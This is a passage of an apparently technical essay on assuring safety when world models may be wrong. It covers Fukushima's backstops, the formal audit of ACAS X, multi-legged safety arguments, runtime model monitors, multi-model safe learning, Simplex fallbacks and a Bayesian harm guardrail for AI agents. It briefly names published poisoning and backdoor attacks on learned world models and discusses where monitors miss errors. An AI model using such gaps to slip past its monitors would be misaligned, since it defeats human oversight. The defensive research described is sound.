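Japan established a new nuclear regulator in 2012, and its rules took effect in 2013. They require operators to reassess earthquakes, tsunamis and other external hazards, guard against internal flooding, and prepare for a loss of all alternating current, which powers most pumps. Reassessment can correct a known error, such as the assumption about the Japan Trench, but the new estimate can also be wrong.

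In March 2012, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing all alternating current and normal access to cooling water after an external event beyond those the plants were designed for. The industry's programme, FLEX, keeps portable pumps and generators at the plants and more equipment in two national centres. The plans start from what the plant has lost, so engineers do not have to predict whether a flood, a storm or something unforeseen will cause it.

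Let $S$ be the set of plant conditions in which the portable equipment is meant to work. Claiming that the plant will never enter $S$ requires a model of every hazard that could put it there. The backstop relies on the narrower claim that people can restore cooling from any condition in $S$. An error about tsunamis does not affect this claim unless the tsunami leaves the plant outside $S$ or damages the backstop itself.

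TEPCO's plans for severe accidents assumed that alternating current would soon return, and that batteries and compressed air would remain available. They did not cover an accident at several units at once, or roads too damaged for outside help to arrive. On 11 March the plant went straight into a condition the plans did not include.

The fire engines at Fukushima came close to being such a backstop. They could pump water into a reactor whatever had stopped the normal cooling, and operators at Unit 1 prepared the route for the water in time. But the pressure inside the reactor was too high for the engines' pumps, and the operators lacked the battery power and compressed air needed to open the relief valves and lower it. The first water went in about 12 hours after the tsunami, long after the core had been damaged. Two days later, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged fire engines and hoses, which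 cut off the seawater going into that reactor and delayed the supply to Unit 1 when it was ready to restart.

Using portable equipment therefore still requires a correct model of the reactor, including its pressure and how long the fuel can go without cooling. It also requires connections that fit, instruments that work and people who can reach them through rubble and radiation. The order requires plants to protect the equipment from external events, and that protection again depends on the hazard estimate. A generator stored at 10 m would have been useless at Fukushima, even if it could have powered any pump on the site. Storing equipment in several distant places weakens this dependence, but the equipment then takes longer to arrive.

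A fallback for an AI system could follow the same principle by moving machinery to a safe state whenever something goes wrong, without diagnosing the cause. It would not depend on predicting the cause correctly, but somebody would still have to know which states are safe. The automatic shutdown at Fukushima worked at every running reactor, but three of them melted down anyway because a reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops. At the invented water plant, the fallback could close every valve without knowing what went wrong, but acid already in the hypochlorite tank would keep releasing chlorine.

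## An aircraft collision-avoidance system audited with a second model

Before the Fukushima accident, a second model of the tsunami predicted danger, but nobody acted on it in time. A second model had more effect on ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing ACAS X to replace the system that large passenger aircraft already carried. During development, outside researchers checked its advice against their own model, and the developers began to change ACAS X as a result.

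ACAS X gives advice only about vertical movement, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its developers described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model that assigns probabilities to what happens next, given the current situation and the action taken. In this model, each aircraft may climb, descend or turn, whether or not there is an advisory. The developers then used a computer to calculate which advisory has the best expected score in each situation, rather than writing rules for choosing between them. A near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, lowers the score by a great many points, and an advisory lowers it by a few because needless alerts disturb pilots.

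ACAS X stores the scores in a very large table. In flight, it looks up the current situation, interpolates between neighbouring entries and sometimes adjusts the result, for example near the ground. A mistake in the model of encounters used to compute the scores can make them wrong, and repeating the optimisation with the same model would not expose the mistake.

### Proving which advice is safe

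In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) built a model without probabilities, in which aircraft move continuously according to differential equations. After most advisories, the pilot has up to five seconds to respond and must then accelerate vertically at no less than a quarter of gravity. The pilot may also climb faster than the advisory requires. Both aircraft must keep a straight horizontal course, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, must also keep a constant vertical speed.

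If the advisory is to climb and the intruder should pass below, the worst case is a pilot who does the minimum. Suppose that this pilot reacts at once, and measure heights and vertical speeds relative to the intruder. Let $v$ be the present vertical speed, $v^*$ the higher speed that the advisory requires, and $a$ the minimum acceleration. After $t$ seconds the aircraft has gained at least

$$h_{\min}(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{if } t < (v^*-v)/a, \\[4pt] v^*t - \dfrac{(v^*-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

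Suppose the intruder starts $r$ feet ahead and $h$ feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at $u$ feet per second. The advisory is safe if, at every moment $t$,

$$|r - ut| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_{\min}(t) - 100.$$

In words, at every future moment either the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 feet below the other aircraft. The researchers used a theorem prover to show that no near collision can occur in their model if every advisory meets a condition of this kind. They also proved that the condition is equivalent to a few inequalities about the present situation, so a computer could check each table entry with simple arithmetic instead of simulating the flights.

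### Billions of disagreements

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted a table entry as a counterexample if its advisory failed the condition but another would have passed. They excluded situations in which the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to pass. They first checked head-on encounters in one version of the table, then the whole table of the next version. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to advisories that a later one can correct.

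| Comparison | Situations | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, head-on encounters, first advisory followed for good | 4.5 million | 32,782 | 0.7% |
| Later version, first advisory followed for good after three seconds | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion | 2.3% |
| Later version, a second advisory may correct the first | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million | 0.005% to 0.14% |

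The range in the last row covers sixteen combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The 2.3% is uncertain because the extended study repeated that check and found about the same number of counterexamples in a reported total of only about 196 billion situations, which would make the share nearly 8%. None of these figures is a share of flights, because the table's entries lie closer together where encounters are more dangerous.

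Most of the disagreements reflected a limitation of the second model. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, but the researchers first assumed that the pilot would follow the original one forever. Allowing for one correction to the advisory removed at least 94% of the counterexamples. The remaining counterexamples may not be dangerous either, because the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

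In one counterexample, the system's advice creates a danger. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If both continue, they will pass after 22 seconds, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder passes 67 feet below it, a near collision unless a later advisory increases the separation.

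Inspection of the table showed that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause of the disagreements, and the developers started improving the estimates. They had already found a similar case in their own simulations. They tolerated some other disagreements, in which ACAS X deliberately waits before disturbing the pilot. The researchers turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the full system. They also discussed with the developers whether to build the proved conditions into ACAS X, for instance as a final check to replace an unsafe advisory.

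### What the two models did not share

The audit was informative partly because it used different mathematics from the design. Jeannin and colleagues contrast it with an analysis by von Essen and Giannakopoulou, who calculated the probability of various undesirable events in a Markov decision process based on ACAS X's design. That analysis inherited many of the design's assumptions, along with its errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. The audit modeled motion as continuous, so its prediction of when two aircraft would meet could differ from the table's.

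The researchers also searched systematically for failures. Simulations of typical encounters mostly produce situations the designers had in mind, but this comparison covered entries that a typical flight might never reach. Each counterexample came with an advisory that would have passed, which gave the developers a specific alternative to consider.

The team was different too, although not fully independent. Its members worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, but the FAA paid for the work and they collaborated closely with the developers. This gave them access to the tables and made it easier to get problems fixed. It didn't remove several assumptions that the audit had in common with the system:

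- Sensor data. The comparison assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. ACAS X allows for some uncertainty in flight, but a steady error in an altimeter could lead it to the wrong table entry, and the audit would not reveal this.
- Pilot response and aircraft performance. The researchers took the five-second delay and the minimum acceleration from a design document for ACAS X. A pilot who starts a climb of 1,500 feet per minute five seconds later than that will be 125 feet lower, which is more than the vertical distance that defines a near collision.
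- The definition of a near collision. If 500 feet by 100 feet were too small for some aircraft, the table and the proof could both accept the same dangerous pass.

A second model can expose an error only in situations that it covers, and the audit's model covered less than ACAS X's own in some respects. It left out turns, which ACAS X's own model includes. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for restricting the intruder's manoeuvres so severely that their guarantees are limited in real encounters. The comparison also left out the values that ACAS X interpolates between table entries and the adjustments it makes in flight.

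### What a second argument is worth

Suppose one safety argument is wrong with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.10. If they are independent, both are wrong with probability $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$. An assessor who knows nothing about their dependence can be sure only that the probability is at most 0.05, because both cannot be wrong more often than the better one is. The exact value is

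$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.05 \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}).$$

For example, if an error in the first argument raises the probability of an error in the second from 0.10 to 0.40, the probability that both contain errors is 0.02. That is better than relying on the first argument alone, but four times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Regulators and engineers had used pairs of arguments for years before anyone had a theory of how much they help. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain used two arguments for its protection software, and a British defence standard suggested combining a proof with statistical testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to analyse such combinations in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), where each argument is called a leg. A later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability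 claims* (2004), separates two sources of doubt. The evidence in a leg may be too weak, or the assumptions that give it meaning may be false.

Let $\alpha$ be the doubt that remains about a claim when a leg's assumptions are true, and $p$ the probability that they are false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

$$\alpha(1-p) + p.$$

With both quantities at 0.1, this is 0.19. More evidence of the same kind reduces $\alpha$, but the bound never falls below $p$.

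Suppose we add a second leg of the same quality, and let $r$ be the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. If we assume, again cautiously, that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, the bound becomes $\alpha(1-r)+r$.

| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Doubt about the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.10, because they are always false together | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 |
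| 0.01, as under independence | 0.109 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

Combining a proof with testing can help more, because a proof with true assumptions leaves no doubt about the claim. If the proof's assumptions and the tests' assumptions each have a 0.1 probability of being false, the bound is 0.19 for testing alone, 0.10 for the proof alone, and 0.019 for both together if their assumptions fail independently. If the two sets of assumptions are always false together, the bound for both is 0.10, the same as for the proof alone.

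Bloomfield and Littlewood think it is unreasonable to assume independence here, for much the same reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs. Engineers who discover that their tests did not resemble real use should also wonder whether they misunderstood the system's purpose when they wrote the specification. Similarly, an error in one world model is a reason to doubt a second model whose builders learned from the same textbooks.

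### Favourable evidence that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined a safety argument with two legs, a proof and testing, for the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The proof can mislead if the specification is wrong, and the tests can mislead if the oracle, which judges whether each result is correct, is wrong. In one example, the doubt about the claim was 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both, so adding the second leg removed almost two thirds of the doubt.

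The benefit depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together. In another example, an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the specification is wrong, then learns that the proof has succeeded and that 4,602 tests have produced no failures. The remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

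Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good news should make an assessor less confident. In one case, where the argument had only a testing leg, 17,921 failure-free tests reduced confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. The assessor initially expected the system to fail about once in 2,500 demands, so the tests should have produced about seven failures. When none appeared, the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. This reduced confidence in the claim because the assessor believed that a faulty oracle usually accompanies a faulty specification, and that a system built to a faulty specification would be very unreliable.

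A milder version can occur with two legs, testing and verification. In Littlewood and Wright's model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but may fail against a correct one if it has faults. A successful proof is therefore slight evidence that the specification is wrong. If the test oracle is very likely to share that error, the proof can slightly reduce the confidence gained from testing. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce these effects.

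The reasoning is sound and applies to safety monitors. An absence of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected the danger. The air monitors at the starch plant in Atchison could not detect the danger there.

### How much error an auditor can remove

An adversarial auditor tries to find situations in which a world model gives the wrong answer, so that its builders can repair it. Suppose the model contains a dangerous error with probability 0.02, the auditor finds 90% of such errors, and every repair works. The probability that an error remains is then

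$$0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002.$$

Now suppose that half of the possible errors are invisible to the auditor, perhaps because the auditor and the builders rely on the same mistaken chemistry. The auditor still finds 90% of the others, and the probability falls only to

$$0.02 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.011.$$

In the earlier example of three safety layers, the joint failure probability was 0.0043. The first audit would reduce it to about 0.0004, and the second to only 0.0024.

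Adding auditors with the same blind spot as the first hardly helps. If a second such auditor finds 90% of the errors outside that blind spot that the first missed, the probability of a remaining error falls from 0.011 to 0.0101. An auditor who finds only half of all errors but shares no blind spot with the first lowers it to 0.0055. A developer who can pay for two audits should therefore be willing to accept a less thorough second auditor who has a different background.

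The size of the blind spot is hard to estimate. Planted errors have the same limitation here as in tests of safety layers, so an auditor could find every planted error and still miss half of the real ones.

### What clean trials establish

Testing a system many times without a failure gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

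$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 clean trials, we can be 95% confident in the statistical sense that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. For 99% confidence the numerator is about 4.6, and Bloomfield and Littlewood accordingly use 4,603 failure-free demands for the same limit.

The calculation is valid only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as they would in actual use. Suppose the world model is wrong about a type of plan that makes up one in 100,000 test cases. There is a 97% chance that 3,000 random tests will include no such plan. But an AI system that searches for high-scoring plans might propose such a plan in one of every 100 uses, because the modelling error gives it a high score. The calculation would then give an upper limit of one in 1,000 for a failure that occurs in one in 100 uses.

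Adversarial trials do not meet this requirement either, because the auditor chooses them to be difficult. Failing to break a model in 3,000 attempts may be better evidence than 3,000 ordinary tests, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the auditor was to find an error of the relevant kind, which $3/n$ does not measure.

Prior evidence can make failure-free trials more valuable. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for $n$ hours without failure, the chance of another $n$ hours without failure is about even. If earlier analysis already gives 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, we can expect about $10n$ more hours without failure. They also write that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering,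 so if the confidence comes from a safety proof, the 95% has to allow for an error in the world model as well as in the proof.

### Auditing learned and formal world models

Research on auditing world models learned from data is growing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works and traces errors through six stages, from the data a model receives to the feedback that updates it. It lists at least one published attack for each stage, such as BadDreamer for data and observations and TrojanWorld for feedback and updates.

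The survey gives several reasons why auditing predictive accuracy is not enough. A model trained to predict rewards may treat two situations as the same even though an action is safe in only one of them. Realistic images can also hide mistakes about cause and effect. And because a planner compares many actions, it tends to favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so the error on the chosen plan can be large even when the average error is small. An auditor therefore has to test the model together with the planner. Wang and colleagues set out to identify gaps, including the lack of measurements that would connect a model's test results to safety in operation.

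Developers can also audit a system with a learned world model that simulates what the system would do. Wang and colleagues argue that the value of this evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is and whether its simulations cover the conditions of actual use. They also warn that when one network both proposes actions and predicts their results, as in some designs, shared data and internal representations can cause common-mode failure. If such a network has never learned that acid and hypochlorite react, it may propose mixing them and score the result as harmless.

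AI systems have already found faults in Lean's proof checker, and ARIA's planned tools would show human reviewers edge cases in formal models. Searching a world model for errors is harder to automate fully. If an AI system gets a proof checker to accept a contradiction, that proves the checker is faulty. A strange prediction from a world model is only a reason to investigate, and finding out whether it is wrong takes evidence from outside the model. For ACAS X, that evidence came from a second model and an inspection of the table. For the invented water plant, a chemist could get it by mixing small amounts of acid and hypochlorite in a fume cupboard, if an auditor had thought to ask for the test.

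## A controller proved safe against several models, with checks during operation

The auditors of ACAS X compared it with a second model during development. Engineers can also compare a world model with real events while a system is operating. This run-time model check has to detect that events no longer match the model's predictions early enough for the system to switch to something safe, but it does not have to anticipate any particular modelling error.

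### Turning a proof into a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a check from the safety proof. In the 2014 conference version, they explain that the check is needed because "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

The method starts with a model of machinery under software control. In each cycle, the controller picks an action, and the model then follows its equations of motion for a limited time until the controller picks again. A theorem prover shows that every run of the model from an acceptable starting point stays safe. The monitor then checks whether at least one run of the model leads from each sensor reading to the next.

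Searching through the runs during operation would take too long, so the theorem prover does most of the analysis in advance. It tries to prove that a suitable run exists for every pair of readings. The proof cannot be completed, because some readings do not fit the model. The conditions that the prover could not establish are plain arithmetic, and the monitor checks them against each new pair of readings.

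A car braking towards a stationary obstacle makes a simple example, worked out here by hand rather than by the theorem prover. The model assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least $B$. One reading gives its speed $v$ and its distance $d$ from the obstacle, and the next, $t$ seconds later, gives $v^+$ and $d^+$. The readings fit the model if some constant deceleration $c \ge B$ explains both changes:

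$$v^+ = v - ct, \qquad d^+ = d - vt + \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2.$$

Since $c$ must equal $(v - v^+)/t$, we can eliminate it. If $\varepsilon$ is the longest time allowed between readings, the monitor condition is

$$0 < t \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le v^+ \le v - Bt, \qquad d^+ = d - \tfrac{1}{2}(v + v^+)\,t.$$

With $B$ at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must slow to 19.4 m/s or less within a tenth of a second, so a reading of 19.6 m/s at that point violates the condition. A practical monitor would allow for sensor error and physical effects that the model neglects.

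Mitsch and Platzer call this a model monitor, and add two others. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the machinery and replaces any command that the proof does not cover. For the car, it would block acceleration that left too little room to stop after the next decision. A prediction monitor checks whether a deviation of up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. This is needed because the system may already be unsafe by the time the model monitor detects a deviation.

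Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an acceptable state and every pair of readings satisfies the model monitor, the system is safe at the latest reading. In the earlier notation, a safety proof needs $W(a) \subseteq M(a)$, a claim about everything that could happen. The monitor uses sensor readings to test only whether the actual course of events has stayed within $M(a)$ so far. Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee about the next moment is possible without a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model.

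One monitor can protect several layers, because a deviation casts doubt on every proof that uses the model. In the earlier example with three layers, suppose a monitor detects half of all modelling errors in time and the fallback then prevents harm in 80% of cases. Together they would prevent 40% of the joint failures that modelling errors cause, lowering the joint failure probability from 0.0043 to 0.0026, as much as adding a fourth layer would. This assumes that the monitor detects errors that defeat all three layers as reliably as it detects others.

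### Acting safely under every remaining model

A system that detects a deviation from its model also needs a way to respond. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a system that learns by trial and reward, and takes only actions that the proof allows as long as reality fits its single model. After a deviation, it stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn a way back to situations that the model describes, but no proof covers its actions during that time.

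*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of models. Designers can start from one model with a safety proof and generate variants, for instance by adding a disturbance to the motion or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Software adjusts the controller and the proof along with the equations, so each variant has its own proof. The designers still have to think of the ways the first model might be wrong.

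During operation, the system repeats three steps:

1. It discards every model whose monitor rejects the latest pair of readings.
2. It lists the actions that are safe according to all the remaining models.
3. It takes one of these actions, observes the result and learns from the reward.

The safety theorem assumes that one model in the initial set is accurate, meaning that whenever the system takes an action this model allows, the world responds in a way the model also allows. It also assumes that in every state, at least one action is safe according to every model not yet discarded. Under these assumptions, no reading can contradict the accurate model, so it is never discarded. Every action the system takes must therefore be safe according to that model, and so every state it reaches is safe. The system does not need to know which model is accurate.

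A second version of the algorithm sometimes requires an action that would distinguish between the models, chosen from the actions that are safe according to all of them. If every wrong model can be ruled out by such an action in every state, the probability that any wrong model remains tends to zero.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that had to keep its distance from the car in front. An unknown factor that changed at random between episodes multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the single-model method of 2018 had 204. The new method also earned more reward. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it, then avoided a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The system restored the full model set between the two tasks, because a model that is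 wrong at the intersection may be right at the crosswalk.

These results are good evidence that relying on a single slightly wrong model can cause crashes that a set of models avoids. But the experiments were designed for sets that contain the true model, so they do not show what happens when the true model is missing.

### Braking on a road that may be wet

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller has one model for a dry road, where full braking slows the car at exactly 8 m/s², and one for a wet road, where it slows the car at exactly 4 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $B$ takes $v^2/(2B)$ metres. The sensors measure changes in speed to within 0.1 m/s, and we ignore the delay between decisions. The table also includes an icy road, for which the controller has no model.

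| Road | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Speed lost in 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 1.6 m/s |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 50 m | 0.8 m/s |
| Icy (no model) | 2 m/s² | 100 m | 0.4 m/s |

While both models remain possible, the controller has to start braking 50 m from the obstacle, twice the distance the dry-road model requires. If the road is in fact dry, the car loses 1.6 m/s in the first 0.2 seconds. This contradicts the wet-road model, so the controller discards that model. The car is now 46 m from the obstacle, travelling at 18.4 m/s, and needs only 21 m to stop. It can release the brakes and drive another 25 m before it has to brake again.

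Until the car brakes, both models predict the same motion, so the controller cannot tell from its readings which one is right. It could test which one is right by braking for 0.2 seconds while the obstacle is still 80 m away, which is safe under both models. On a dry road, the car would lose a little speed but would not have to brake at 50 m.

The method works here because the wet-road model makes an exact prediction. A model that put the deceleration at "4 m/s² or more" would be correct on both roads, and the controller could be proved safe with that model alone. But no reading on a dry road would contradict it, so the controller would always have to start braking at 50 m. A controller with several precise models can recover some of the usefulness lost with a single sound overapproximation. But even a very unlikely model restricts the car until a reading rules it out.

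On the icy road, the controller starts braking at 50 m as before. After 0.2 seconds the car has lost only 0.4 m/s, which refutes both models. The check has worked, but the car needed 100 m to stop, so even with the brakes fully on it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. If the controller had tested the brakes at 120 m and kept them on once both models had failed, the car would have stopped with 20 m to spare.

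The controller would need a separate rule for when observations have ruled out every model. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action, including full acceleration. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the set contains an accurate model, but a real system should treat an empty set as an emergency.

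### What the checks miss

The car's natural fallback is to brake, which it was already doing on the ice, and the proof that braking would be enough relied on the same wrong figures for the road. Mitsch and Platzer's fallback has a similar weakness, because it comes from the controller in the verified model. The monitor can correctly detect that the model is wrong and then switch to an action that was proved safe only in that model. The backup in Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example is less exposed to this problem, because its own world models make weaker assumptions about traffic.

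A monitor can also miss a change in something that nobody measures. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their guarantee holds even when variables irrelevant to the model and its safety condition change freely. In their example, a water tank must not overflow, and the water's temperature is irrelevant. This makes monitoring practical, since no system can measure everything. But engineers use the model to decide what is irrelevant, and the model may be wrong about that.

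The tank monitor checks that the new water level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the time. Suppose that acid runs into the hypochlorite tank at the invented water plant at the rate the model expects. The level rises as predicted, so the monitor detects no error while chlorine gas escapes. The theorem remains true because the tank has not overflowed. A sensor that measured the strength of the hypochlorite would eventually reveal the error, but by then people might already have breathed the gas.

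*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information. This helps when the sensors poorly measure a quantity that the model includes, but not when the model leaves out a chemical reaction.

Monitoring also cannot reveal errors about situations the system has not yet encountered. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen use the same route. The robot might get no evidence that the model is wrong until it collides with one. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data about them.

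The paper also describes an existing family of methods that keep a set of plausible world models and change the system's behaviour only if the change can be shown to be an improvement under every model in the set. These methods need a lot of data and so far do not scale to general problems.

### Measuring the error of a learned model

Fulton and Platzer's models are equations that people can read. Many robots instead learn a world model from camera images, and such a model has no list of assumptions to check. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure how wrong a learned model has recently been and adjust the robot's caution accordingly.

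They start with a safety filter, which can override a robot's planned action. The filter gives each predicted situation $z$ a safety value $V(z)$, the smallest safety margin the robot would reach from there if it acted as safely as possible. If the value is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned. But the robot learns these values by practising inside the world model, so if the model predicts safer outcomes than would really occur, the values will be too high.

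At each step, Cao and Bansal compare the situation that the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest images. They use the recent errors to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction $\hat z$, then take the lowest safety value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

The radius grows, up to a fixed maximum, when the predictions are poor and shrinks when they are accurate. The robot starts with the maximum because it has no recent errors to go by.

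The first test used a simulated car that had learned from 1,500 trips without any slippery ground. In the test, one zone made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle that it hit under the competing methods. One of those methods, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Inside the zone, the predictors still agreed with one another but were what Cao and Bansal call "confidently wrong".

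In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model had only its natural errors, the new method had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the model's time step, the new method had the most successes. UNISafe had fewer failures in those conditions, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

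The third test used a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal made 480 runs, in which the arm replayed movements that had previously succeeded or failed. When the camera images arrived late, their method rescued twice as many of the movements that had previously failed as the best competing method. Because the movements were replays, the test does not show how well the robot would continue its task after an intervention.

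Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. They do prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is weak with the settings used in the tomato test. In at least 75% of trajectories, the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of the steps, plus a correction of $17/T$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps. The limit also assumes that new trajectories resemble the ones used for calibration.

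The check is not fully independent of the model either. The program that infers the current situation combines the images with the model's prediction, so an error in how the model represents the scene might affect both sides of the comparison.

### What a fallback can safely depend on

Simplex is an older design in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex, unverified one approaches danger. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors are similar but also check whether the system still complies with the whole model. A verified fallback tends to be overcautious because it uses little information. Giving it more information can make it depend on the system it is meant to guard against.

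*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a self-driving car. In an earlier design, Perception Simplex, a neural network drives and a separate program looks for obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The program provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that depends on its distance, and stops the car if the network has missed it. But the program does not detect lanes, so it also stops for obstacles beside the car's path. The new design lets the program use the lanes that the network detects.

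The researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from one function to another wherever a fault could spread. They prove that the fallback may use an output of the driving network if no path of arrows connects that output with obstacle detection in either direction. The fallback may not use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because a fault in that output could cause errors in the network and the fallback at the same time.

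The theorem guarantees protection when obstacle detection fails and lane detection is right. If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. For example, if a fault has an even chance of spreading along each arrow, it reaches the car's planner with probability 0.5 in the old design, 0.625 in the new one and 0.75 with no fallback. Bansal and colleagues consider the added risk acceptable because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

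They tested the designs in a driving simulator without traffic, with ten runs in each case. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
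| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Bansal and colleagues also sent information about obstacles from the fallback to the planner, so that the planner could try to steer around them. In a different simulator, the car then completed 29 of 39 trips with an obstacle in its lane. All these results assume working sensors and brakes, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection.

The definition of independence is weaker than it sounds because two functions with no path between them can still share a cause. In the test car, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so an error early in that network could corrupt both outputs. The error would then reach the fallback through the lanes, even though the theorem forbids the fallback from using that part of the network directly. A stricter test would check the diagram for common ancestors as well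 as paths.

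## A guardrail that weighs many theories of the world

Fulton and Platzer's controller discards a model as soon as one reading contradicts it. This works for exact models of a braking car, but many theories only make an observation more or less likely. A system can instead weight its theories by the evidence and check each proposed action against several of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out what such a check can guarantee.

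A theory here is a world model that assigns probabilities to observations and, for each action, a probability of harm. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$. After the data $D$, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the data:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau).$$

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's. A guardrail can then reject any action for which this estimate exceeds a limit. In practice some theories are far more plausible than others, so the guardrail also needs a rule for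 which ones it may ignore.

### Two bounds on the probability of harm

Both of the paper's main bounds assume a finite or countably infinite collection of theories. The collection must contain the true theory $\tau^*$, the one that generates the data, with prior probability above zero. The bounds also assume exact posteriors and some technical conditions that ordinary sensor readings satisfy.

The first bound further requires that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that no two theories predict the same distribution. The posterior of $\tau^*$ then tends to one, so from some point on it exceeds that of every other theory. Write $h(\tau)$ for the probability of harm under $\tau$, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm. Once $\tau^*$ leads,

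$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

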